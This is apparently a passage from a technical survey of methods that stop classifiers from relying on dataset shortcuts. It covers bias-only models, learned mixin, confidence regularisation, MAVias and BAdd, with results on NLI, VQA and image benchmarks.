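$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + g(x)\log r\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,w\cdot h}\big).$$

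Here $h$ is the main classifier's last hidden layer and $w$ is a vector trained with the rest of the network. The formula keeps $g$ positive, so the network can't reverse the sign of the bias model's contribution. Setting $g = 1$ gives the plain product, and $g = 0$ would remove the bias model's contribution. This method is called the learned mixin.

The learned mixin's weakness is that the network can set $g$ to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut as it would in ordinary training. Many combinations of $g$ and $z$ fit the training data equally well, so minimizing the loss need not produce an unbiased $z$. Xiong and colleagues note that their guarantee therefore does not cover the learned mixin. To discourage small values of $g$, Clark and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the entropy of $\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log r)$. For the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, this entropy is 1.10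 when $g = 0$, 0.64 when $g = 1$ and 0.16 when $g = 2$, so the penalty falls as $g$ increases.

However, the penalty can push $g$ past 1. With $g$ fixed at 2, the bias component would give the shortcut's class a probability of 0.97, and the best main classifier in the table above would give it only 0.06. The penalty's strength therefore has to be tuned on data in which the shortcut fails. Clark and colleagues had no such validation sets, so they followed earlier work and tuned on the test sets, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. They chose strengths from 0.005 to 2. All their results with the penalty are probably somewhat optimistic as a result of this tuning.

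### Tests with a planted shortcut

Clark and colleagues controlled the bias exactly by adding a token to the start of each hypothesis in MNLI. The token indicates the correct label 80% of the time in the "Indicator" version and only 3% of the time in "Excluder", where it mostly rules one class out. The token is random in the test set. The bias-only model's only input is this token.

The "Dependent" version breaks the independence assumption by adding a second token at the end of the hypothesis. In 80% of examples, the end token is "0" and the first token indicates the correct label 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the end token is "1" and the first token is random. The end token is an input to the main classifier but not to the bias-only model.

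| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent | Dependent, shortcut still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.36% | 68.06% | 63.23% | 87.90% |
| Reweighting | 75.44% | 70.36% | 69.81% | 85.50% |
| Product of experts | 76.27% | 77.33% | 71.85% | 84.98% |
| Learned weight | 76.29% | 77.80% | 75.75% | 77.70% |
| Learned weight and penalty | 76.77% | 77.90% | 75.79% | 76.65% |
| Unbiased training data | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.86% | 78.86% |

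Reweighting does poorly on Excluder because the bias-only model gives the correct class a probability of about 50% on almost every example, which makes the weights nearly equal. The product uses the bias-only model's whole distribution, including which class the token rules out, and scores less than two points below a network trained on unbiased data.

On Dependent, the plain product over-corrects. When the end token is "1", the first token carries no information, so an unbiased classifier should give the class indicated by the first token an average probability of 33%. The product gave it 22.5%. The bias-only model always gives that class a high probability. The main classifier has access to the end token, which shows when this prediction is uninformative, so it learns to subtract the bias-only model's output from its own. This cancels the bias while the two outputs are added together, but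 once the bias-only model is removed, the subtraction remains and pushes the class's probability too low.

By the formula above, complete cancellation would have lowered the figure to about 6%, so the network had learned only part of the correction. The last column also shows that the product scored 13 points higher when the shortcut was valid than when it was random, which means it still relied on the first token elsewhere.

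The learned weight fixed both problems. It averaged 0.00 when the first token was random and 1.91 otherwise. The class named by a random token got 34.5%, and the gap between the two test sets shrank to two points. The entropy penalty made almost no difference here because the weight never collapsed to zero without it.

### Results on real datasets

Clark and colleagues then tried three existing benchmarks. VQA-CP is the set of image questions whose common answers change between training and test. HANS takes networks trained on MNLI and tests them on sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Networks that equate shared words with entailment get half of these pairs wrong. In Adversarial SQuAD, the network must find the answer to a question in a passage with an added distracting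 sentence that resembles the question.

| Training method | VQA-CP | HANS | MNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.18 | 62.40 | 84.24 | 42.54 | 80.61 |
| Reweighting | 40.06 | 69.19 | 83.54 | 41.55 | 80.59 |
| Product of experts | 39.93 | 67.92 | 82.97 | 47.17 | 78.63 |
| Learned weight | 48.69 | 64.00 | 84.29 | 42.25 | 80.39 |
| Learned weight and penalty | 52.05 | 66.15 | 83.97 | 51.84 | 75.94 |

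The SQuAD columns show F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, and the other columns show accuracy in percent. The HANS and MNLI figures are for BERT, a pretrained language model. No method is best on every benchmark, and the best one on each usually loses some accuracy on familiar data.

#### Questions about images

With a bias-only model that saw only the question type (one of 65), the plain product barely helped. The learned weight with its penalty gained almost 13 points and beat the adversarial results of Grand and Belinkov by nearly ten points. The learned weights also looked sensible. They were high for "Is this a black bear?", where the usual answer for that question type is a good guess, and close to zero for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" is not a possible answer.

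Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, give reasons to discount most of this gain, since the inverted answer frequencies in VQA-CP reward a preference for answers that were rare in training. They drew answers at random with inverted training frequencies, without looking at the image, and compared the result with published scores:

| Method | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions |
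|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% |
| Learned weight | 72.8% | 14.6% | 45.6% |
| Learned weight and penalty | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the learned weight's improvement is on the first two kinds of question, where random guessing does better. On the other questions, which are much harder to game, the improvement is three points. Some of the weights Clark and colleagues show for common question types are above 4, large enough that they could push the main classifier towards opposing the usual answer instead of ignoring it.

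Teney and colleagues also report scores for the same methods trained and tested on VQA v2, where the answers are better balanced. The version with the penalty reached 56.4% and the version without it 63.3%, so the penalty lowered accuracy on familiar data by 6.9 points. They recommend testing the same network on familiar and unfamiliar data, with 8,000 training examples held out for the familiar test, and judging VQA-CP results by the "other" questions alone.

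#### Sentence pairs

For HANS, the bias-only model was a linear classifier with five features measuring word overlap and word similarity between the two sentences. It was built to give "neutral" and "contradiction" equal probability, so it could only separate entailment from the rest. Its training data was also weighted so that entailment and non-entailment counted equally, to keep it from learning a class prior.

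The averages in the main table hide a large shift in what BERT answers. Averaged over the three kinds of sentence pair in HANS, the accuracies are:

| Training method | Pairs with entailment | Pairs without entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 26.4% |
| Reweighting | 77.7% | 60.6% |
| Product of experts | 64.7% | 71.2% |
| Learned weight | 98.1% | 29.9% |
| Learned weight and penalty | 96.1% | 36.2% |

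The product gained 45 points on pairs without entailment and lost 34 on pairs with it. Much of this change came from BERT answering "entailment" less often when all the words match, and only the net gain of 5.5 points reflects better discrimination between the two kinds of pair. The learned weight kept the old accuracy on pairs with entailment and otherwise changed little.

Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs on HANS, so they averaged eight runs. Xiong and colleagues later ran each method five times and got similar averages of 61.2% for ordinary training, 68.1% for the product and 65.5% for the learned weight, with standard deviations above three points. They list He and colleagues' version separately, at 66.5%. Its loss is the same as the product's, so the 1.6-point difference suggests that small gaps on this benchmark mean little.

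Later work has raised accuracy on HANS only slightly. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reports 72.6% with a method that doesn't require knowing the bias in advance, compared with 69.2% for Clark and colleagues' reweighting. The newer method's accuracy on MNLI was 82.7%, below reweighting's 83.5%.

#### Reading comprehension

On Adversarial SQuAD, the bias-only model scored each sentence of the passage by how many distinctive words it shared with the question. Without the penalty, the network set the learned weight close to zero, at an average of 0.13, which made it useless. With the penalty, the average rose to 5.16. Compared with ordinary training, the score then rose by more than nine points on adversarial passages and fell by almost five on ordinary ones. Weights this high may be less of a concern here than in VQA-CP. The bias-only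 model gives every word in a sentence the same score, so it has very low confidence in any exact answer, and scaling up its output partly corrects for that.

These figures come from a bias-only model that ignores pronouns and numbers. Clark and colleagues designed it that way because the distracting sentences never repeat pronouns or numbers from the question, so the design relies on knowledge of how the test was built. Without this change, the adversarial score was 48.30 and the ordinary score was 74.14.

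They also built a test, TriviaQA-CP, by removing all questions about places from a trivia dataset and testing on those questions. With a bias-only model built on a name tagger, exact-match accuracy rose from 41.2% to 44.4% with the product and to 47.8% with the learned weight and penalty. On familiar questions, it rose slightly from 59.3% to 60.0% with the product and fell to 57.7% with the learned weight and penalty. The gains were smaller when they removed the questions about people instead.

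### How much the bias-only model should see

He et al. describe logit addition as fitting a residual, because the main classifier learns what the frozen model leaves unexplained. They tried three bias-only models on the same task. One took only the hypothesis as input, one took handcrafted measures of word overlap and negation, and one took all the words of both sentences without their order.

The third bias-only model captures the most, reaching 81.2% on SNLI by itself. Much of that accuracy must reflect what the sentences mean, because a sentence's words narrow down its meaning even without their order. Adding this model's logits reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 90.8% to 84.7%. An older network that only compares individual words fell from 85.3% to 62.6%, because the bias-only model had already captured most of what that network could learn. Adding the hypothesis-only model's logits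 lowered BERT's accuracy by one point.

For HANS, the overlap measures worked best overall, raising BERT's average F1 score on pairs without entailment from 7 to 58. The hypothesis-only model can't detect word overlap, but it still raised the score to 48. A large part of the gain therefore apparently comes from something other than modelling the right shortcut. It may come from the extra emphasis on hard examples. It may also come simply from longer training, because He and colleagues trained BERT for eight epochs with the logits added and only four without.

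Sanh and colleagues tested how strong the bias-only model can be. As bias-only models, they used small versions of BERT that saw the complete input, expecting a small network to learn mostly shortcuts. A network with 4 million parameters reached 67% on MNLI, and the main classifier trained with it still reached 81%. When the small network had 41 million parameters, the main classifier got 97% of the HANS pairs without entailment right but only 3% of those with entailment. Its accuracy on MNLI was 28%, which is worse than guessing among three labels. When the bias-only model can do the task, the main classifier is left to learn from the few examples that model gets wrong, and so it learns to contradict that model's predictions.

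Like a conditional adversary, logit addition needs some training examples in which the spurious feature conflicts with the label. He and colleagues planted a token in SNLI that revealed the label in a chosen share of training examples. When the share was 90%, ordinary networks lost about 20 points on test data with random tokens, while networks trained with a hypothesis-only model's logits added lost at most about 5. When the token revealed every label, the bias-only model was always certain and right, so the main classifier received no gradient.

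Each known shortcut can have its own bias-only model. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) applied reweighting and product of experts to three known biases, with a frozen bias-only model for each. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) also uses several bias-only models but trains them together with the main classifier, which causes other problems.

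### Reducing the loss on familiar data

Some loss of accuracy on familiar data is unavoidable because the shortcut works there, but part of the loss has other causes. Clark and colleagues point out that the main classifier has little need to solve examples that the bias-only model already solves, so the method effectively shrinks the training set. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found in *Mind the Trade-off* that the new errors a BERT network made on MNLI after training with the product were largely on such examples. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored accuracy on MNLI, but performance on HANS became as poor as before.

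#### Calibrating the bias-only model

Xiong and colleagues found that the usual bias-only models for sentence pairs were badly calibrated, so they added a calibration step before training the main classifier. One option is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single learned number, changing the model's confidence but not its predicted labels. The other is Dirichlet calibration, which learns a linear transformation of the log-probabilities and can also change the predicted labels.

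With Dirichlet calibration, the product's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.7% on HANS and from 82.8% to 84.1% on MNLI, almost the 84.2% of ordinary training. The word-overlap model was overconfident, so calibrating it helped on both datasets, as the theory predicts. Calibrating the hypothesis-only model, which was underconfident, lowered accuracy on MNLI slightly, from 83.2% to 82.7%, and left results on harder MNLI examples about the same or slightly better. With the learned weight, calibration lowered accuracy on HANS, and in image classification the gains were inconsistent. Still, calibration takes little compute, and it makes sense to use it by default for the plain product.

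#### Mixing in the ordinary loss

Sanh and colleagues add the main classifier's ordinary loss to the product's, with a weight of 0.3. With the smallest bias-only model, this raised accuracy on MNLI from 81.4% to 83.3% but lowered it from 56.4% to 41.4% on HANS pairs without entailment. On Adversarial SQuAD, it raised F1 from 54.9 to 56.8 on the adversarial passages and from 83.1 to 86.5 on the ordinary ones. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the bias-only model had learned something useful about that task, which training with the product alone kept out of the main classifier.

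#### Confidence regularisation

Utama and colleagues use the bias-only model without adding its logits at all. They first train a "teacher", an ordinary network with the same architecture as the main classifier, and record its probabilities $t_k$ for every training example. They then flatten these according to $\beta$, the probability that the bias-only model gives to the true label:

$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-\beta}} .$$

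The main classifier trains on the flattened probabilities $s$ instead of the labels. Suppose the teacher gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the bias-only model gives the true label a probability of 0.1, the targets are 0.87, 0.06 and 0.06, almost unchanged. If it gives the true label 0.8, they become 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. The main classifier still learns the right answer from an aligned example, but with less confidence. The flattening has no settings to tune, so it avoids the problem of choosing them on the test set.

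In their own five-run comparison, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1% while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3%. The product reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. The main classifier's confidence also matched its accuracy better, with an average gap of 5.4 points on MNLI, compared with 9.0 for ordinary training and 7.7 for the product.

About three of the eight points gained on HANS came from copying a teacher rather than from the bias-only model, since training on the teacher's probabilities without flattening gave 64.4%. Flattening never changes which answer the teacher ranks first, so a main classifier can match its targets and still use the shortcut, only with less confidence. Its answers change only where the lower confidence lets other evidence outweigh the shortcut.

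The method did much worse on a task with a stronger shortcut. The task was Quora Question Pairs, in which a network decides whether two questions ask the same thing. The test set, PAWS, contains question pairs that share most of their words but usually differ in meaning.

| Training method | Quora, duplicates | Quora, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
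| Ordinary | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Learned weight | 77.5% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Confidence regularisation gained only ten points on the PAWS non-duplicates, compared with about forty for the other two methods. Those two lost more than 25 points on the duplicates, so again much of the change comes from predicting "non-duplicate" more often. Utama and colleagues attribute their weak result to the training data. Word overlap alone is enough to classify almost 80% of the Quora pairs correctly, and the bias-only model gives the true label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the flattened targets are therefore close to uniform and carry little information.

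Adding more conflicting examples to the training data helped. With 2,500 PAWS pairs added, confidence regularisation reached an overall accuracy of 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary network trained on the same mixture.

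## Training the bias head and the main classifier together

When the bias-only model is trained first and then frozen, it contributes a fixed amount to each training prediction, and the main classifier learns what remains. Some methods instead train both parts at once. This saves a training run, but either part may then learn the shortcut.

### How MAVias builds its bias head

Sarridis and colleagues designed MAVias for photographs whose spurious features nobody has listed. They count everything in a picture that does not help to define the class as potentially spurious, and they describe it in words:

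1. RAM, an image-tagging model with a vocabulary of 4,585 words, lists what each training photograph contains. The tags for one Waterbirds image include "bamboo forest", "branch", "perch" and "parrot".
2. GPT-4o, a language model, receives the name of the class and the tags in batches of 100. It returns the tags that describe the object itself, and the program keeps the others as irrelevant.
3. OpenCLIP, a model that maps text and images into one vector space, turns each photograph's irrelevant tags into a single vector $e$. Its input is "a photo of" followed by the tags.
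4. A trainable linear layer maps $e$ to a vector $v$ in the encoder's feature space.
5. The main classifier's own head turns $h$ into $z_{\text{main}}$ and $v$ into $z_{\text{tag}}$.
6. The program adds the two sets of logits and computes the loss on the sum.

Training updates the encoder, the shared head and the linear layer together.

GPT-4o marks the tags as relevant or irrelevant separately for each class, which could leak the label. If it marks "swim" as relevant to waterbirds but not to landbirds, then "swim" can reach the bias head only from photographs of landbirds. The bias head's input would then contain more information about the label than the background provides.

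### Tying the sizes of the logits together

The loss has a second term, which compares the lengths of the two logit vectors:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(z_{\text{main}} + z_{\text{tag}}) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(\|z_{\text{main}}\| - \lambda\,\|z_{\text{tag}}\|\Big)^2 .$$

$\lambda$ is the target ratio of the main logits' length to the tag logits' length, and $\alpha$ scales the penalty for missing it. (Both are unrelated to the adversarial weights of the same name.) With $\lambda = 0.6$ and tag logits of length 5, the second term is zero when the main logits have length 3. If the main logits have length 5, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 adds 0.1 to the loss.

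| Dataset | α | λ |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| UrbanCars | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet9 | 0.001 | 0.7 |

UrbanCars contains composite images of urban and country cars, in which the background and a second object each match the type of car 95% of the time. ImageNet9 groups ordinary photographs into nine broad classes.

Sarridis and colleagues chose these values by grid search. They found that $\alpha$ matters little between 0.001 and 0.1 and that the best $\lambda$ is usually near 0.5. They recommend a smaller $\lambda$ for more biased data but did not always follow this themselves. They used a larger $\lambda$ for Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird type in 95% of images, than for their CelebA subset, where the spurious feature matches the label in 90%.

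### Adding logits and adding features

In their formulas, Sarridis and colleagues give $v$ one number per class, but in their implementation section they give it the same size as $h$. Only the second version works with a shared head, because a ResNet-18 encoder outputs 512 numbers, and a head built for 512 numbers cannot take the two-number vector that the formulas give for two classes.

If the head is linear, with weights $W$ and constants $\rho$, then

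$$z_{\text{main}} + z_{\text{tag}} = (Wh + \rho) + (Wv + \rho) = W(h+v) + 2\rho .$$

Adding the logits is therefore the same as adding the feature vectors before the head, except for an extra $\rho$ that is the same for every photograph. Training can compensate by halving $\rho$, but only one $\rho$ remains at test time. If training fitted $2\rho$ to the class frequencies in Waterbirds, which give "waterbird" log-odds of −1.20, the deployed classifier would apply only −0.60.

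Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *BAdd*, add the features directly. They first train a separate network to predict the spurious feature from the image, and take $v$ from its last hidden layer. They then freeze that network and train the main classifier with $W(h+v)+\rho$ as its output. Finally, they retrain the head on $h$ alone for 20 epochs, because $v$ won't be available when the classifier is used. They call this last step optional because it adds less than one percentage point.

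BAdd and MAVias use the same arithmetic but get $v$ from different sources. In BAdd, $v$ comes from labels of the spurious feature and stays fixed, while in MAVias it comes from text, through a layer that learns from the task loss. BAdd also has no term for the lengths of the logits. BAdd is only partly a joint method because $v$ is fixed, but it isn't equivalent to adding a frozen model's logits, because the head changes throughout training and the contribution $Wv$ can grow or shrink.

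*BAdd* worked better when the features were added at later layers. On digits with coloured backgrounds, it reached 98.1% accuracy with the addition at the last of four layers and 97.7% at the third. It reached 85.8% at the second layer and 74.6% at the first, both below the 90.8% of ordinary training. After an early addition, $v$ passes through nonlinear layers together with the image features, and the equality above no longer holds.

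In another ablation, which is harder to interpret, the researchers concatenated $h$ and $v$ instead of adding them, and accuracy on the most biased digits fell from 91.7% to 36.5%. A linear head on the concatenated vector computes $W_h h + W_v v + \rho$, which is logit addition with separate heads, so it should work once $v$ is removed. The researchers explain the drop by saying that weights on $v$ do harm when colours are random. That would be true only if $v$ still contributed at test time, and then the experiment would be weak evidence about concatenation itself.

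### Where the shortcut ends up

The task loss depends only on the sum of the logits. Suppose the background shifts the combined log-odds by 2.94, which corresponds to the 95% match in Waterbirds. The two parts can divide this shift in any way:

| Log-odds from the bias head | Log-odds from the main classifier | Main classifier's probability for the matching bird, from background alone |
|---|---|---|
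| 2.94 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 2.94 | 0.95 |
| 4.94 | −2.00 | 0.12 |

All four rows have the same training loss, but the main classifier ignores the background only in the top row. In the bottom row, it has learned the shortcut in reverse.

#### Learning speed

The loss also sends the same gradient to both parts. If $\hat p$ is the combined prediction and $\mathbf{1}_y$ is a vector with a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere, then

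$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial v} = W^\top(\hat p - \mathbf{1}_y).$$

The split therefore depends on how quickly each part can change its output. Suppose each part multiplies the background signal by a single weight that starts at zero. If both learn at the same rate, they end with the even split in the table. If the bias head learns nine times as fast, the main classifier keeps a tenth of the shift, and its probability for the matching bird is 0.57.

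In MAVias, the bias head has an early advantage over the encoder, because OpenCLIP's vectors probably already separate water from forest and a single linear layer can quickly learn to use that separation. The encoder has to extract the same information from pixels, although a pretrained encoder may already represent backgrounds well. In BAdd, $v$ encodes the spurious feature from the first training step.

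Sarridis and colleagues explain BAdd's success in similar terms. Once an ordinary network predicts digits from colour, training on a batch with conflicting examples makes it rely less on colour. The loss on the next aligned batch then jumps, and training on that batch makes the network rely on colour again. They showed this by inserting two conflicting batches every 200 steps. With $v$ present, the loss on aligned examples stays near zero, and the network keeps what it learned from the conflicting ones.

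#### What the length term can and cannot do

When there are two classes with equal and opposite logits, and the bias head's log-odds have the same size on every photograph, the length term can be zero only if the main classifier's log-odds have the same size on aligned and conflicting photographs. A classifier that uses only the bird meets this condition, but one that combines bird and background does not, because its log-odds are larger when the two agree.

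But a main classifier that uses only the background also satisfies the condition. The penalty also favors a clean split only weakly. If the background contributes log-odds of 1 to a mixed classifier that meets the target on aligned photographs, the penalty raises the mean loss by only 0.0025 with the Waterbirds settings. A network can also change the length of its logit vector without changing any prediction, because adding the same constant to every class's logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

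The term may help more by keeping conflicting examples difficult. If the bias head assigns log-odds of −2.94 to the right class and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the target for the main classifier is 1.77. The sum is −1.18, so the combined probability of the right class is 0.24 and the task gradient stays large. On an aligned photograph, the same calculation gives a combined probability of 0.99.

Sarridis and colleagues report that removing the term on Waterbirds lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.7% to 89.4% and raised average accuracy from 94.5% to 95.2%. The 89.4% is still far above the 60% to 74% that ordinary training reached in earlier papers, so most of the improvement does not depend on the term.

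#### The theoretical argument

The supplement to MAVias tries to prove that conflicting images dominate the updates, as they do whenever logits are added. It assumes that the tag logits favour the right class much more strongly on an aligned image than on a conflicting one of the same class. One step of the proof requires the derivative of the right class's probability $p$ to be smaller on the aligned image. This is not generally true, because the derivative is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is tiny when $p$ is near zero as well as when it is near one. The conclusion still holds because the gradient of the log loss is proportional to $1-p$.

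A bigger problem is that the argument assumes the bias head has already learned the shortcut. The supplement also contains a proof that the main classifier becomes unbiased if $z_{\text{tag}}$ matches $\log P(y \mid b)$ up to a constant. Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge this condition and rely on the length term to meet it, but no part of the loss trains $z_{\text{tag}}$ to predict the label by itself.

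They did check what the bias head had learned, using the 4,000 urban cars in the UrbanCars training set:

| Background | Second object | Images | Bias head's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Country | 10 | 0% |
| Country | Urban | 190 | 54.2% |
| Urban | Country | 190 | 67.4% |
| Urban | Urban | 3,610 | 98.4% |

A good bias-only model would produce much the same pattern. If the country cars have mirror-image counts, mixed surroundings don't help predict the type of car, so an accuracy near 50% is appropriate. The table is good evidence that the bias head learned the shortcut, but it doesn't rule out that the main classifier learned some of it too. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether the bias head's probabilities are calibrated.

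Sarridis and colleagues got a more encouraging result in a toy experiment. They placed points on two interlocking crescents and added a third coordinate that separated the classes perfectly. An ordinary network used only that coordinate. When the main network was trained jointly with a bias head that received only that coordinate, it learned the crescents. A frozen bias-only model that was certain and always right would have left the main network no gradient, so joint training may have an advantage when the shortcut has no exceptions, though the evidence for this is a single small example.

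### Giving the bias head its own loss

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, deal with the ambiguity more directly. They wanted to remove shortcuts without naming them in advance, on the assumption that shortcuts are simpler than the real task. They train a small network and a large one together and keep only the large one, along with the class frequencies. The loss is

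$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(z_{\text{large}} + z_{\text{small}} + \log P(y)\big) + 0.2\,L_{\text{task}}\big(z_{\text{small}} + \log P(y)\big).$$

The second part, which the MAVias loss lacks, trains the small network to learn the shortcut itself. The class frequencies have their own term so that the sum does not include them twice.

Clark and colleagues also try to make the two networks' features independent among examples with the same label. For every batch, they refit each network's final linear layer to predict the labels as well as possible on its own, before adding the two networks' logits. If both networks encode the background, each contributes log-odds of 2.94 for the bird type that matches it. The total of 5.89 gives that type a probability of 0.997, although the match holds only 95% of the time. This raises the mean loss from 0.20 to 0.30, and training can lower the loss by removing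 the background from one of the networks.

This rules out an even split but doesn't determine which network keeps the shortcut. That depends on the extra loss and the difference in size. When Clark and colleagues used two networks of the same size, the results were often worse than with ordinary training, and the network meant to be simpler was often at least as accurate as the other on familiar data.

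In experiments, training the small network first and freezing it made the large network do poorly, sometimes close to chance, because the small one had learned much more than the shortcut. A frozen bias-only model therefore needs a restricted input, and making the network smaller is not enough.

The table shows accuracy on tests where the shortcut fails. The last column gives results with a bias-only model that was built for that shortcut and then frozen.

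| Test | Ordinary | Joint | Joint, with refitted layers | Frozen model of the known shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, coloured backgrounds | 67.8% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 84.6% |
| VQA-CP | 57.7% | 37.3% | 66.1% | 70.3% |
| MNLI, harder subset | 75.6% | 77.2% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| HANS | 61.0% | 64.3% | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| Animals, misleading backgrounds | 78.4% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 87.7% |

Refitting the layers was essential for VQA-CP, made little difference on the sentence pairs and slightly hurt results on the animal images. The networks classified nearly all the animal training images correctly, which Clark and colleagues think made the refitting problem degenerate. They raised the score on VQA-CP from 66.1% to 68.4% by discarding answers to which the small network gave almost no probability. Refitting also requires batches of at least 256 examples and makes training take 1.3 to 2 times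 as long.

The frozen model of the known shortcut was best in all five rows, though joint training was about a point ahead on two other digit tests. The frozen model also lowered accuracy on familiar data much more. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI was 76.9% with the frozen model and 83.3% with joint training, and on the full animal test set it was 78.4% and 90.1%. Clark and colleagues suspect that joint training only partly removes the shortcut, which would explain both its smaller gain and its smaller loss on familiar data.

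### Results for MAVias

On the standard Waterbirds groups, MAVias reached 93.7%, while the best competing method that doesn't use background labels reached 88.7%. BAdd and last-layer retraining, which use those labels, both reached 92.9%.

On the CelebA subset, MAVias classified 87.1% of the bias-conflicting images correctly, compared with 84.9% for the best method without labels and 88.7% for the best one with them. In the paper's main text, hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature, but the supplement reverses these roles.

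Sarridis and colleagues also defined groups from the tags. For each class, they selected the tags on which an ordinary network was more accurate than usual, then separated images with at least one such tag from the others. They reported that MAVias had a worst-group accuracy of 66.7% on CelebA, compared with 31.5% for the best competitor. The corresponding figures were 75.4% and 64.7% on Waterbirds, and 84.4% and 69.0% on UrbanCars. These groups give MAVias an advantage because its own tags define them. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of groups, since MAVias scored 18 points higher on the usual Waterbirds groups.

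The ImageNet9 results use altered versions of the test photographs:

| Test images | Ordinary | MAVias |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Background from a random class | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Background from the next class | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Object on black | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Object cut out | 64.2% | 53.0% |
| Background with a black box over the object | 35.2% | 21.8% |
| Background with the object's box filled in | 44.7% | 32.5% |

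A classifier that used only the object should do badly in the last three rows, where the object is missing. MAVias lowers all three scores by 11 to 13 points. Guessing among nine classes would give about 11%, so the network still uses something other than the object. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the object's outline, which stays visible when the object is cut out, but the outline can't explain the 32.5% accuracy on images where background fills the whole box.

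The method is not very sensitive to the choice of language model. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.6% with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and 91.9% with the weakest model tested. Replacing OpenCLIP with BERT, which was trained only on text, gave 91.7%. The tag vocabulary matters more. When Sarridis and colleagues shrank the vocabulary, worst-group accuracy was still 91.1% with 30% of the words left, but fell to 79.4% with 20%. GPT-4o identified only 72% to 79% of the tags that people judged relevant, so the bias head also received some core features.

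### Results for BAdd

BAdd's evaluation covers seven benchmarks. The table gives results for five of them, each in its most biased setting. For the face images, the task is to recognise gender, and the table reports accuracy on bias-conflicting images.

| Benchmark | Spurious feature | Ordinary | Best competitor | BAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased-MNIST (digits) | Background colour, 99.9% match | 11.8% | 90.5% | 91.7% |
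| FB-Biased-MNIST (digits) | Background and digit colour, 99% match | 25.5% | 42.0% | 69.5% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10 (objects) | Texture, 99.5% match | 23.1% | 34.1% | 35.7% |
| UTKFace (faces) | Age, 90% match | 46.5% | 71.7% | 73.6% |
| CelebA (faces) | Heavy makeup | 86.7% | 87.2% | 92.7% |

BAdd's large gains are on data with more than one spurious feature. With only one, it is usually just slightly better than the best earlier method, and on Waterbirds the two tie at 92.9%.

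Sarridis and colleagues report how far accuracy on UrbanCars falls when the background and second object both conflict with the car. It fell 3.9 points for BAdd and 5.9 points for the next best method, which uses a separate image augmentation for each bias. But BAdd started at 91.0% and the other method at 96.7%. Subtracting the falls gives 87.1% for BAdd and 90.8% for the other method, so BAdd was still less accurate despite its smaller fall.

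Accuracy depends strongly on the source of $v$. A vector derived from the true colour label gave 65.4% accuracy on the most biased digits, compared with 91.7% for features from a trained colour classifier. On UTKFace, with age as the spurious feature, the figures were 61.8% and 73.6%. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that a trained network captures visual variation that a label leaves out. Training a classifier on the spurious feature's labels is therefore probably better than using the labels directly. Where there was little or no bias to remove, BAdd did not reduce accuracy, which stayed at 99.3% on the digits.

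### Several biases at once

BAdd handles several spurious features by adding all their vectors to $h$ with equal weight. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) extends this in a two-stage method called GMBM. In the first stage, each spurious feature has its own encoder, which learns to predict that feature while the main classifier trains. GMBM computes the cosine similarity between $h$ and each bias vector $v_j$, turns the similarities into weights with a softmax, and adds the weighted vectors to $h$.

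With one spurious feature, the weight is always 1, and the method is the same as BAdd with a jointly trained bias encoder. With two, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88, because cosines lie between -1 and 1. The weights always sum to 1, so adding more features lowers each weight. The task loss also updates the bias encoders, so they can learn core features too.

The second stage drops the bias vectors from the prediction and fine-tunes the main classifier on $h$. For each bias vector it takes the part perpendicular to $h$,

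$$l_j = v_j - \frac{h\cdot v_j}{\|h\|^2}\,h ,$$

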